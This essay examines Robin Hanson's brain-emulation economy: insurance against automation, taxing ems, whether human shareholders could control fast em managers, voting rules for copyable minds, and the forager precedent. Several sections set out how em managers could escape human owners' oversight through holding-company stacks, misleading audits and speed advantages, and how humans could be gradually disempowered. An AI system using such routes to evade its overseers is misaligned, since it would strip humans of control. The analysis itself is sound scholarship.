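People could follow Hanson's advice to depend less on their own earning power by selling part of their future wages. For example, a woman who expects to earn $50,000 a year for 40 years could sell a fifth of that income. At 5 per cent interest, an investor should pay her about $170,000, which she can put into a global fund. If ems arrive and she loses her job, she keeps the fund, and the investor takes the loss on the wages she sold.

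This works best while most people think the danger is remote. If investors believed that wages had a 5 per cent chance of disappearing each year, they would pay only about $93,000 for the same share. They would also worry that she might work less hard after selling. Hanson wrote that the law would have to allow such trades and that some tax systems instead encourage people to put nearly everything into one house. He expected some people to ignore the risk and later demand that politicians rescue them.

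In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes insurance that needs no insurance company. People would first define an event, *E*, such as the share of adults in the labour force falling from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years, before some set date. They would then split each share in a global fund into two certificates. One would become a full share if *E* happens and be worthless otherwise, and the other would become a full share only if *E* does not happen. Workers would buy the first, and investors who think *E* unlikely would buy the second. Since the fund already holds the assets, nobody has to trust an insurer to survive a disaster in which every customer claims at once.

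Hanson calculates that insuring a job that pays $30,000 a year against a 1 per cent yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. That policy pays out only one year's wages, although the job is lost permanently. If assets then doubled every year, the $30,000 payout would earn enough to replace the wage indefinitely. At a return of 5 per cent, replacing the wage would take $600,000, and the insurance would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the wage. The $300 policy is therefore enough only if automation brings the explosive growth that Hanson predicts.

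The definition of *E* leaves another gap, since the workers' paper would pay nothing if the decline took eleven years. Hanson adds that everyone could use the papers' prices as a warning of how likely *E* was. The prices would be only a rough guide, because the fund might be worth much more if *E* happened. If *E* had a 5 per cent chance of happening and would triple the fund's value, the workers' paper would trade at about 14 per cent of the price of a full share.

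Hanson reports that he has not persuaded anyone he knows who worries about AI to pursue the plan. He suggests that technology firms could buy the papers for their employees, and cities for their residents. Somebody would have to buy them for the poorest people. Hanson writes in his book, in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, that a billion people live on subsistence wages today. These people have no money to spare for insurance.

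The philosopher Tom Parr argues in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022) that policy on technological unemployment, including how much cover governments provide, should follow people's own attitudes to the risk, without assuming that paid work is good for them. On that approach, a government would not need to preserve jobs for people who would rather have the income.

Another proposal, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, is for the government to buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares when they turn 18 and forbid them to sell it for some time. This would reach people who could never save enough themselves, but it would miss anyone already over 18 unless the government included them too. It would also have to exclude ems, because a clan could claim a million portfolios by making a million copies. Bostrom warns that if new minds receive resources from a common pool, their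 numbers will probably grow until the pool runs short.

### Taxing ems to compensate humans

If people fail to prepare, governments could tax ems and give the money to those who lose out. Hanson preferred this to a ban. A tax of $100 a year on each of 100 billion ems would raise $10 trillion, or $1,250 for each of 8 billion humans. If each copy is counted separately, the tax would transfer money from poor to rich, as Hanson acknowledged. An em whose hardware costs $1 an hour needs $8,760 a year just to keep running, while some of the humans receiving the money would be millionaires.

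The answer changes if wealth is counted by clan. A clan of 8 million ems with $1,000 each owns $8 billion, far more than almost any human family. A tax on large clan fortunes would therefore look progressive but take money from some of the poorest individuals in the economy. Hanson makes this point about redistribution among ems, but it applies equally to humans, since each human is in effect a clan of one.

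However, the ems who pay the tax might not bear its cost. Ems keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to what a copy costs to run. If the government adds a tax of ten cents an hour, copying stops sooner and the wage settles about ten cents higher, so the ems who exist are no poorer than they would have been. The tax falls on the owners of firms, land and machines, who pay more for labour. As long as humans own most of this capital, a tax on ems is largely an indirect tax on rich humans. The tax also prevents some copies from being made, and how bad that is depends on whether failing to create someone harms her.

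Governments could also tax those humans directly, at a very low rate. After twelve doublings in the illustration above, human wealth is 1,157 times its original size. A one-off tax of 1 per cent on that wealth, divided equally, would give every human more than eleven times what the average human owned at the start. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

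Governments would have to identify the losers, and Hanson observed that political systems have often failed to find bargains that would leave everyone better off. Governments would also need something to tax. If a few em cities produce nearly all the world's income, a country without one may find that its citizens own little except local shops, offices and houses that have lost their customers. Hanson warns on Overcoming Bias that plans to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly for this reason. Such a country would have to buy shares in other countries' computing industries before the boom, while its citizens still had wages to tax.

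## Would owning the emulation economy mean controlling it?

Humans who owned most of an em economy would be rich, but ems would run it. In June 2016, Caplan and Hanson argued about whether the owners would still be in charge. The argument began over the word "marginalized", which Hanson used in his book to describe humans because they would no longer be the world's main inhabitants and would live far from the em cities. On Econlib, Caplan called this a bizarre definition. He asked readers to suppose that foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's financial assets and housing. Even if none of them ever ran a company or sat on a board, he argued, nobody would call them marginalized, because they would be fabulously wealthy and "ultimately in charge".

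In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson conceded most of the facts. He wrote that humans could "for a while own most of the em world" and so direct how its spare resources are spent. He had chosen his wording because people at his talks complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood how much humans would own. Caplan answered on Econlib that such complaints were silly, comparing humans to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars.

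Hanson's best reply to this is a comment under Caplan's first post. A reader had assumed that humans would control the ems from the beginning. Hanson answered that controlling isn't always so easy, and told him to consider how much "control" stockholders have over public firms today. If they have very little, Caplan's comparison counts against his own argument.

### Interests and powers

A child can own a business that a guardian runs. The child has an interest in the business, meaning she expects to benefit from it, while the guardian has power over it. The economist Gardiner Means used this example to distinguish ownership from control. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), he defined control as the actual power to choose a company's board of directors, and asked who had it.

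Shareholders owned the Pennsylvania Railroad but plainly did not control it. At the end of 1929 its largest shareholder held about a third of 1 per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. An owner that small could attend the annual meeting and make no difference, abstain, or sign a proxy giving his vote to a committee. The managers appointed the committee, so in effect they chose their own successors. The closest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals who elect his successor.

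Means estimated that managers controlled 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and that the companies they controlled held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. Berle and Means later wrote in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that an investor in such a company surrenders his wealth to those in control and may end up receiving only "the wages of capital".

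Berle and Means were somewhat early. Cheffins (2018), in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, notes that their book had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies it classed as under management control. A government inquiry that could compel companies to hand over their records found that in 1939 only 61 of the 200 largest had no dominant owner. But ownership kept spreading, and by 1950 at least three quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1 per cent of their company's voting stock.

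A determined owner could still win. John D. Rockefeller Jr., his family and his charities together held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana. When he asked its chairman to resign, the chairman refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. In the proxy fight that followed in early 1929, Rockefeller wrote to the other shareholders at his own considerable expense, hired eminent lawyers, and won with 59 per cent of all the votes. Means wondered whether anyone with the same stake but less money and prestige could have done it.

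### What shareholders do now

Institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds have since bought most of the shares that individuals used to hold. In 2016, at the 20 largest American companies without a controlling shareholder, the five largest institutions held an average of 21 per cent of the stock and the 50 largest held 44 per cent. Cheffins finds that institutions rarely use the power that such concentrated ownership should give them. A fund that pays to improve a company has to share the gain with every other shareholder, including rival funds that paid nothing. By one count, companies ask shareholders to vote on 250,000 resolutions a year, and asset managers rely heavily on advisory firms for guidance on how to vote.

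Some hedge funds do buy a stake in a badly run company and campaign for change, often with the institutions' support. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon think this alliance has made Berle and Means's account obsolete. Cheffins disagrees, because the campaigns seldom reach the biggest companies. Only 5 per cent of 319 aggressive campaigns in the United States in 2016 targeted a company worth more than $10 billion. Meanwhile, much of the money has gone to index funds, which copy a stock index and compete by charging low fees. Spending on oversight would raise their fees without improving their results relative to the index.

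This evidence covers American public companies up to 2018, and companies with a founding family in charge behave differently. Still, it shows a gap in Caplan's example. A single majority shareholder of General Motors would control the company, but the majority stake in Hanson's scenario is divided among several billion humans. Most of them would have even less say than an investor in the Pennsylvania Railroad. A few very rich humans might hold blocks as large as Rockefeller's and be able to dismiss an em chief executive. Caplan would then be right about them, but not about the rest of humanity.

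### A proxy fight that lasts 156 years

Today's owners and managers at least think at the same speed. If the managers were kilo-ems, which run at a thousand times human speed, a month between two decisions by a human owner would last about 83 years for them. Newspapers followed Rockefeller's campaign from 10 January to 8 March 1929. A kilo-em chairman would have experienced that period as 156 years in which to prepare his defence.

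In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson guesses that an em has a useful career of perhaps a subjective century before it has to retire to a slower speed. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, that is about five weeks, so ten generations of managers could serve between one annual meeting and the next, each chosen by the one before.

Measuring in subjective time overstates the problem in one respect. The managers can think for 83 years in a month, but they can't build factories any faster than the machinery allows. A company that grows in step with an economy doubling every year has only about 6 per cent more plant after a month, so its owner finds it little changed. If the economy doubles every month, half of the plant is new to her.

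Legal changes have no such speed limit. Managers could issue new shares, shift assets into a subsidiary and rewrite the voting rules in an afternoon. Means describes how, in 1930, the Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads with assets of over $2 billion through an investment of less than $20 million. They used a stack of holding companies, each with a controlling stake in the one below. If every stake is just over half, the majority owner of the top company controls the whole stack, even though her interest in the second company is only about a quarter and in the third about an eighth. Em managers could use a stack like this to take control away from human shareholders while still paying them every dividend.

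Humans could also use it first, while they still owned nearly everything, by putting the voting shares of important companies into structures that kept human control even as the human share of wealth fell. They could add a rule requiring these companies to give human owners thirty days' notice before issuing new shares or selling large assets. How long such a rule survived would depend heavily on how fast the economy grew. Delaying an expansion by a month would leave a company about 6 per cent behind its rivals in an economy that doubles yearly, but half their size in one that doubles monthly.

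### Hiring ems to watch ems

Human owners would need em lawyers, auditors and advisers to keep up. An auditor who runs as fast as the managers can follow what they do, but the owner cannot follow the auditor. If a kilo-em auditor sends the owner a one-page summary every day, each page covers nearly three years of work, and she has no way to tell whether it is accurate. Constant auditing would also be expensive. At $1 an hour for human-speed hardware, an hour of a kilo-em's own time costs about $1, but keeping one on watch for a calendar year costs nearly $9 million. Small investors would have to share auditors through a fund, and would then have to trust whoever ran it.

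Even if ems were docile, as Caplan predicts, their human owners might not control them. A docile em bookkeeper obeys whoever gives her instructions, and her em manager does so every subjective day, while the human owner does so perhaps once every three subjective years.

An owner can at least choose among agents. She could hire auditors from two rival clans and pay each for mistakes found in the other's work. A clan's track record should be unusually informative, since all its members start out with the same character. Hanson expects clans to be units of legal liability, so a clan might put up a large bond and lose it if a member stole. But he warns that nepotism within clans would be a worse problem than family nepotism is now, and could make professional experts unreliable. If only four or five clans did most of the world's auditing, an auditor would often find copies of herself on the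 board she was auditing. Two auditors from the same clan would tend to miss the same things.

Owners could also use pay to influence managers. Hanson expects ems to rely on performance pay more than people do now, and an owner could pay her managers in shares that they cannot sell for a month, which a kilo-em would experience as 83 years. A manager who has to retire within five weeks would still have good reason to want shares that keep their value, because retired ems would run slowly and live on savings. Retired ems would then be slow owners who depend on fast managers, as humans are, and might support the same protections. However, performance pay rewards only what somebody measures. A manager paid according to the share price gains nothing by respecting other things that humans want, and may learn how to raise the price without improving the company.

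With prediction markets, the owner would not need to understand the business at all. Suppose she is deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive. Speculators trade the company's shares in two markets. Trades in the first are cancelled unless the executive is dismissed, and trades in the second are cancelled unless the executive stays. If the price is $110 in the first and $100 in the second, the traders think the company would do better without the executive. Hanson calls this a decision market and expects some clans and cities to bind themselves to follow such prices.

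The two prices can mislead, though. If boards dismiss executives only after a scandal, traders in the first market will set a low price because a dismissal would imply a scandal, even when dismissal would help. A market also needs a question that somebody can settle later without much dispute, such as what the share price is, rather than whether the company has served its human owners well. The owner also needs enough votes to make the board act on the answer, unless the company's charter already requires it to.

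Some of the tools in *The Age of Em* depend on copying. Suppose a manager blames a large loss on a project too secret to discuss. She and the auditor each make a spur, and both spurs enter what Hanson calls a safe, a sealed computer that outputs only a yes or no. Inside, the manager's spur shows the files to the auditor's. The auditor learns whether she would accept the explanation without learning the secret. An owner could also have her agents spend some of their time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An em lawyer offered a huge bribe would then have to wonder whether the offer was a test. Both methods are better for checking clear, isolated questions of honesty than for catching a slow drift in a company's purpose. They also require the owner to trust whoever built the safe or the simulation.

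An owner who trusts nobody else might employ an em copied from herself. Hanson expects ems to trust their own clans more than people now trust their families or even identical twins. But the first scans would destroy the brain, so an early owner could not have a copy and remain human. If later scans were harmless, her copy would still be an ordinary investor dealing with managers copied from some of the most capable people alive. After five weeks running at a thousand times human speed, it would also have experienced about a century of life among ems, and might feel closer to them than to her.

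She could limit the drift by starting a fresh copy from the saved file every week. Each copy could study the company for two subjective years, which would take less than 18 hours of real time and cost about $17,500 in hardware. That is cheap for anyone with a large stake. But the copy would learn most of what it knew about the company from the ems who ran it.

### Spending and steering

A shareholder does not need to do any of this oversight to buy a house. She can pay for it with dividends or by selling some shares, even if she has no influence over the company. She can also profit from other people's oversight. Hanson expects hostile takeovers to get more support in the em economy, and if a clan bought a badly run company and improved it, any shares the human owners had kept would rise in value.

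Even quite serious theft might do little harm to humans' purchasing power. If human wealth would otherwise double every month, and em managers secretly diverted 10 per cent of it to themselves each month, it would still grow as fast as in the earlier table. Humans would become vastly richer while their share of the economy shrank. Weak oversight therefore threatens their share long before their comfort. Caplan's retired humans could be very happy with their income while control passed to others.

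To steer the economy, human owners would have to control most em companies. Suppose most humans want em companies to leave a mountain range unmined, or to put off developing a way of merging minds. A single human-controlled company that agreed would lose business to rivals that didn't. The owners would have to make most companies comply at once, and check that they did.

Investors already have something like the means to do this. In 2015 three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, would have been the largest shareholder in 88 per cent of S&P 500 companies if their holdings were combined. Several scholars worry that investors who own competing companies will prefer them to compete less. Cheffins doubts that the three would intervene much, because index funds gain so little from it. But a fund that held most of the shares owned by humans, and whose investors really wanted the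 mountains left alone, could tell every large company on Earth to leave them alone.

It would have to act early. Under the earlier table's assumptions, humans lose their majority during the economy's sixth doubling. Large minority stakes can still win votes, as Rockefeller's did, but only with allies, and by then most of the other shareholders would be ems. Companies would also be selling a growing share of their output to ems and to one another. Like the automated battery company in *Ascended Economy*, some might end up tied to human purposes only by a few shareholders who want yachts, and who could get them without having any say in what else the companies did.

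## How much political power would humans hold?

Human shareholders would need courts to enforce their claims, and courts apply the law that voters or rulers make. In a democracy where emulations could vote, cheap copying would let anyone with enough money create voters.

### The price of an election

Suppose every adult mind has one vote, a party expects to lose an election by 5 million votes, and an em running at human speed costs $1 an hour. The party could run 5 million copies of a loyal member for an hour and win for $5 million. Slower copies would cost even less, because an em's running cost is proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of human speed, 5 million copies would cost $120,000 for all 24 hours of polling day, and each would have about a minute and a half of subjective time to vote.

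In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million AI duplicates of himself just in time to register for the November elections. A waiting period might stop this, but to Schwitzgebel eighteen years seems excessive for minds that are already adult. He thinks seven years, a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, could still lead to political chaos after a few elections. The prices above support his concern, since keeping 5 million slow copies for seven years would cost about $300 million, and the copies would experience the wait as two and a half days.

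Bostrom and Shulman conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of minds.

### Five ways to count

The choice of rule matters enormously to humans. Take a world of 8 billion humans and a trillion kilo-ems, divided equally among 1,000 clans.

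| Rule | Human share of votes | An obvious way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One mind, one vote | 0.8% | Make many slow copies |
| Votes weighted by speed | 0.0008% | Run faster while officials measure speed |
| One vote per clan, with each human as a clan of one | Over 99.9999% | Register some copies as a new clan |
| Votes for humans only | 100% | Bribe or manipulate human voters |
| Separate chambers for humans and ems | A veto | Govern without passing laws |

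If each mind has one vote, an average clan has a billion votes, and humans together have the same number of votes as eight such clans. Those votes could give humans some influence if they voted as a bloc, but humans seldom agree, while a clan's members start out with the same opinions.

Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed would be more feasible, though they would require intrusive monitoring because an em can change speed whenever it changes hardware. Weighting votes by speed would remove the advantage of making slow copies. A thousand ems at a thousandth of human speed would have one vote between them, and 5 million extra votes would cost about $44 billion a year in hardware. But votes would then go to whoever could pay for computing. All 8 billion humans together would have less than 1 per cent as many votes as one average clan.

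Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share her own vote with them. A lawyer who made 999 copies would leave herself and each copy with a thousandth of a vote. Each clan would then have one vote in total, so copying would be useless for winning elections. Humans would also have almost complete control, since a trillion ems would have only as many votes as the adults of a large village. Even if a clan's votes grew with the square root of its membership, humans would still hold 99.6 per cent of the vote.

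Shulman and Bostrom defend such rules by asking what humans would accept if they could duplicate themselves. They expect that people would change their constitutions to stop elections from being decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones", and they think a rule that would be acceptable for humans may be acceptable for digital minds too. This argument is convincing for an em who knows the rule and chooses to make a copy, but less so for the billionth copy, who did not make that choice and has only a billionth of a vote in the city where she works.

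Limits could also apply only to copies made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman say that copies made by illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power even if they had the same moral status as everyone else. This would remove the political incentive to make them, but it would penalise the copies for what their maker did.

Separate chambers for humans and ems would avoid the need to compare the two. If every law needed a majority in both chambers, humans could block any change to property law, however many ems there were. But humans could not use a veto to make the government enforce existing laws. And if the human chamber took a month over a bill, kilo-ems would wait 83 subjective years. Ems would therefore have a strong incentive to move decisions to regulators, courts or private contracts that needed no human vote.

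### Cities run by clans

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few large city-states rather than form a single world electorate. Ems gain from living close together, and virtual reality lets ems up to about kilo-em speed meet anyone in their city without travelling. Congestion would therefore limit cities much less than it does now.

Inside those cities, Hanson expects clans to act as political units and shifting coalitions of clans to dominate. Suppose three clans each have a third of the votes. Two of them can vote to take the third clan's wealth and split it equally. The losing clan can then offer one of the winners 60 per cent to change sides, and the clan left out can make a better offer. No division is stable, because two clans can always do better by agreeing on a different one. Hanson expects such politics to use up a lot of resources through lobbying and constant changes of policy,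 and he thinks ems may try many ways to limit it. In 1994 he also saw an advantage in clans, writing that large copy families could easily find candidates to represent them in a legislature.

Strong central rulers would be more feasible than they are today. A ruler could run faster than her subjects and so supervise more of the government herself. She could also give the most sensitive posts to her own spurs, putting copies of herself in charge of the army, the police and the treasury, whereas a human dictator has to trust generals who might overthrow him. To reassure suspicious citizens, she could let their spurs inspect secret files inside the kind of safe an auditor might use. Hanson adds that the em world would select for personalities that are good at governing others of the same personality, a skill that a ruler surrounded by her own copies would need.

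A city might instead let decision markets choose its policies. Hanson suggests profit or long-term influence as possible goals, neither of which includes human interests. Humans who owned shares in a profit-seeking city would benefit from its success, but the market would choose any policy that raised profits, including one that made the surrounding countryside unpleasant for people.

Hanson also suggests that ems might use random juries of voters and allow the sale of votes and citizenship. A jury of 1,000 drawn from the trillion ems and 8 billion humans would include about eight humans on average. Vote sales could reduce human influence further, since a human with one vote in a trillion would have little reason to refuse even a small payment.

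### The view from outside the cities

Humans in Hanson's scenario live away from the em cities. If the areas where they live remained separate countries, humans would keep all the votes there, and the tiny percentages in the table would apply only to the cities or to a world government.

Each em city has to be in some country, which must decide whether its ems can vote. Suppose 100 billion ems live in a country of 50 million humans. If the country gives ems equal votes, humans would hold only 0.05 per cent of the vote. If it refuses, humans would rule a population 2,000 times their size that produces nearly everything the country makes.

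The country would be in a strong position at first, because it could cut off the city's electricity and cooling water. But if the city's output doubled every year, it could overtake the rest of the country within a decade, even if it started very small. By then the city could build its own power stations and perhaps its own army, and the country might be unable to enforce its legal authority there. An independent city would be simpler to deal with, but humans would have no say in how it treated their investments.

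Humans might have some leverage over ems if ems lived close together. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if all uploads lived in a few megacities, a few big bombs could wipe them out. Human governments already own such bombs. Archive copies stored elsewhere would protect many ems from permanent death, but Hanson thinks they would still fear the destruction of war. Ems running a thousand times faster than humans would also have about three subjective weeks to prepare for a missile that takes half an hour to arrive. The threat might make ems negotiate with neighbouring humans, but it would also give them a good reason to disarm those humans.

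### A state that doesn't need its citizens

Even if humans kept their votes, governments could have less reason to look after them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that elections are only the most visible reason states serve their citizens. States also need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights. It also relies on most people obeying the law voluntarily. Even dictators need people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd or can join a coup.

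Their main example of a state without this dependence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. It doesn't need its citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In Qatar, for instance, where foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents, citizens receive generous benefits from gas revenue but have little say in government.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken all these kinds of dependence at once. Companies that use AI would pay the taxes, automated forces would keep order, and AI would draft and interpret the laws. Each state would automate because its rivals did, so this could happen without anyone plotting against humans. Elections might continue while officials relied more and more on systems that voters could not understand.

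Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in taxing machine labour to support humans, which they call shifting the burden. People who had lost their economic power would depend entirely on political power, just as the state was losing its reasons to listen to them. The government would also gain leverage over anyone living on its payments. Giving each citizen a portfolio of shares would reduce that leverage somewhat, since the dividends would not come from the treasury, but the government could still change the law that protects them.

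Kulveit and colleagues write about AI, and their argument has to change to fit ems. Ems could go on strike, refuse orders and join coups. A state that ran on their work would still need the cooperation of people with human minds, so by the same reasoning it should serve ems. A single em would have little bargaining power, because her employer could replace her within minutes, but a clan that supplied a billion workers would have a great deal. Humans would benefit only if a clan chose to bargain for them too.

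Copying would also make soldiers' consciences a weaker safeguard. In an army of 100,000 different people, a general cannot be sure how many would obey an order to attack civilians. If the soldiers were all copies of one woman, he could test her in a simulation she could not tell from reality and learn in advance what nearly all of them would do. If she refused, he could test someone else to copy instead.

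Taxes would keep the state dependent on humans for longer. In the earlier illustration, humans still own 48 per cent of all wealth after the economy has doubled six times and 7 per cent after 24 doublings, so a flat wealth tax would collect those same shares of its revenue from them. But a government that taxes workers needs them to be healthy, educated and willing to work, whereas shareholders receive dividends even when they are ill and angry. Shareholders would have influence mainly if they could move their money elsewhere or pay for political campaigns, though landed elites have sometimes kept political power for centuries while other people did the work.

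Historians and political scientists disagree about how much democracy owes to this kind of dependence. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* proposes that industrialisation gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage by gathering workers in cities, where they could organise strikes, and by making states rely on mass taxation and sacrifice in war. It acknowledges that no theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted. If ideas about equality or bargains among elites mattered more, losing that leverage would do less damage to democracy.

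Institutions can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still needs Norwegians to work. Retired people are another partial counterexample, since politicians court them even though they neither work nor fight. But they vote in large numbers, and nearly every worker expects to be old one day. Ems would expect to retire as slow ems, not as humans, so a law that protected retired ems would help humans only if it covered them too.

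*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while humans lose power. This assumption is questionable in an em economy, because humans would start with all the votes, courts and armies, and might stop the advance once they noticed they were losing power. They would have less opportunity to do so if the economy doubled every month, because ems could then outnumber them within a typical parliamentary term.

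Kulveit and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that states would lose an important reason to serve humans. The Norwegian case suggests that a country with strong institutions could resist this pressure for some time, but it does not show what would happen after generations in which humans did almost none of the work.

### Whether to give ems the vote

Humans would make the first decision about ems' rights, and it would look easy because giving the vote to the first thousand ems would hardly affect a national election. But after 23 doublings there would be as many ems as humans, and taking the vote away from 8 billion ems would be much harder than never granting it.

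Many people would like to give every person an equal vote, let people reproduce freely and keep humans in charge. If ems count as people, any two of these goals could be met, but not all three. With equal votes and free copying, ems would outnumber humans and gain control. To stay in charge, humans would have to either limit the number of ems or give each em less than a full vote, or none.

Shulman and Bostrom take the case for equality seriously, proposing that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, regardless of what they are made of or how they came to exist. Digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and a society may have good reasons to treat those very unlike human minds differently, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that these reasons don't apply to brain emulations.

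Shulman and Bostrom also consider arguments for favouring humans. If humans held most of the power when they made their agreement with ems, some bargaining-based theories of justice would entitle humans to a large share of the resources. Communities also commonly put their own members first, as states do when they help poor citizens more than poorer foreigners. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to excuse the oppression of other humans, and they ask whether privileges for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. The argument from community also gives no reason to exclude ems who have joined the community, since a man's em accountant may be much closer to him than a human stranger on another continent.

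Hanson made a practical case for including ems. He wrote that slaves and sharply segregated classes have rebelled, while groups whose members live and work among everyone else rarely do. He advised against banishing uploads to space or the seas, taxing them especially heavily, or owning them as software. His book also recommends mixing human and em institutions. Integration might well make violence less likely, but it would not keep humans in office, because if ems had equal votes, they could outvote humans at the first election after they became a majority.

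Employers might try to avoid the conflict by copying only people who did not want rights. Engineers may be able to build other kinds of AI that are content to serve, but an em begins with whatever attachment to freedom its original had. Bostrom and Shulman hold that no AI capable of informed consent should work without giving it. They add that consent is not always enough, since one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Caplan's docile ems would fit that description if they turned out to be conscious.

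Equal treatment would also strain welfare payments. Shulman and Bostrom explain that if ems were entitled to the same basic income as humans, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. They compare unlimited copying to a machine that turned garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Any society with such a machine would restrict its use, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's support or by issuing a fixed number of permits.

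*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it discusses conflates two ways in which digital minds might outweigh humans. A single mind might get more well-being from the same resources than any human could, or digital minds might outweigh humans only because there are so many of them. An em running at human speed has roughly the same claim to a vote as the person it was copied from, so the threat to human power comes from the number of copies. A government could limit that number in advance without treating any existing em as less than a person.

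*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's list for a different reason. It finds the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world its concepts could not describe. Ems fit those concepts better than other AI would, since they want many of the same things as humans. Voting is an exception, because the law would first have to decide whether the citizen was the clan, the individual em or a spur that would last less than a day.

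### A guaranteed minority

Shulman and Bostrom hope that humans and digital minds could both do well under a compromise. They compare three ways of dividing resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that are very efficient at turning resources into well-being, or 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think that in a rich enough world, the third option might be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything. In their later list, they say there is a plausible but weaker case for leaving existing humanity in control of perhaps 10 per cent.

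Someone would have to enforce either share after humans had become a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of well-off digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They ask whether it would be wrong to design minds with that preference, since many people think it would be wrong to engineer a child's opinions. One of their answers is that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. This answer does not work for ems, because an em starts with the opinions of the person it was copied from, and changing them would mean altering a particular person's mind.

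Humans could avoid that by scanning people who already supported the agreement. If those people founded the largest clans, most ems would start out in favour of human rights without anyone editing them. But the method would favour whoever chose the thousand originals, because they would be choosing almost the entire electorate. Competition might also undo this support for human rights if clans that cared less about humans were cheaper to employ.

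Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that exact copying could make institutions extremely stable, because a society could fill its enforcement agencies with minds committed to a constitution or to the rights of a minority, but they note that the same method could preserve a tyranny. They recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any AI police and military forces. If humans were one of those groups and could veto the forces' actions, they would have a protection that did not depend on winning elections, as long as the ems running the forces continued to honour the veto.

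## What does the displacement of foragers by farmers show?

A veto protects humans only inside the institution that grants it. Foragers, who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering, had complete control of their own institutions when farmers spread across Europe, yet in many places they all but disappeared within a few centuries. Hanson treats them as a precedent for what would happen to humans. Caplan, writing on Econlib, imagined foragers who owned most of the industrial world. Since real foragers owned almost none of it, the value of the precedent depends on how much ownership would have helped them.

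### Outgrown without being captured

Farmers did not need to take over anything that foragers had built. Foragers had customs for sharing a large kill, settling quarrels and choosing the next camp, but farmers cleared fields, founded villages and followed their own customs about who inherited a field or a herd. Neither group left written records in 4000 BC, so nobody knows the details, but foragers seem to have had little say in how villages ran.

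Suppose 5,000 foragers live on an island and 50 farmers land there. The number of foragers stays the same, while the farmers, who get more food from each acre, double in number every 30 years. After 300 years there are about 51,000 farmers, and the foragers' share of the population has fallen from 99 per cent to 9 per cent, even though they have lost no votes or battles and still govern themselves as before.

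A rough formula makes the comparison exact. Let *s* be the share of the economy that the old institutions govern, *h* the old group's hold on those institutions, and *k* its hold on the new ones. Its influence over the whole is then

*I* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*k*.

For foragers, *h* stayed near 1 and *k* near 0, so their influence shrank along with *s*. Humans could have a larger *k*. If they fully controlled institutions that governed 1 per cent of the economy and had a 10 per cent hold on the rest, their influence would be about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from their hold on the ems' institutions. Nobody can measure a "hold" that precisely, but the formula shows that humans could run their own parliaments well and still have almost no influence on the world.

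### Britain around 4000 BC

Farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, about a thousand years after it reached the nearest parts of the continent. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of 6 British foragers with those of 67 people who lived in Britain after farming arrived. Nearly all the foragers' ancestry matched that of other western European foragers. On average, about 74 per cent of the farmers' ancestry came from people who had farmed around the Aegean Sea.

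Most of the other quarter probably didn't come from British foragers. The farmers' ancestors had already mixed with foragers on the continent, and early farmers in Iberia carried much of the same ancestry. British farmers had only about 10 per cent more forager ancestry than the Iberians did. Western Scotland is the only place where the team found mixing recent enough that it probably happened in Britain. Two people from Raschoille Cave had forager ancestors about four generations back, give or take three and a half. Forager ancestry increased later in the period in other parts of Europe, but not in Britain.

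The change was quick by prehistoric standards. Brace and colleagues estimate from radiocarbon dates that farmers arrived between 3975 and 3722 BC and reached central England, the last region in their data, between 59 and 386 years later. The sample includes only six foragers, so it doesn't show how long the two groups lived side by side.

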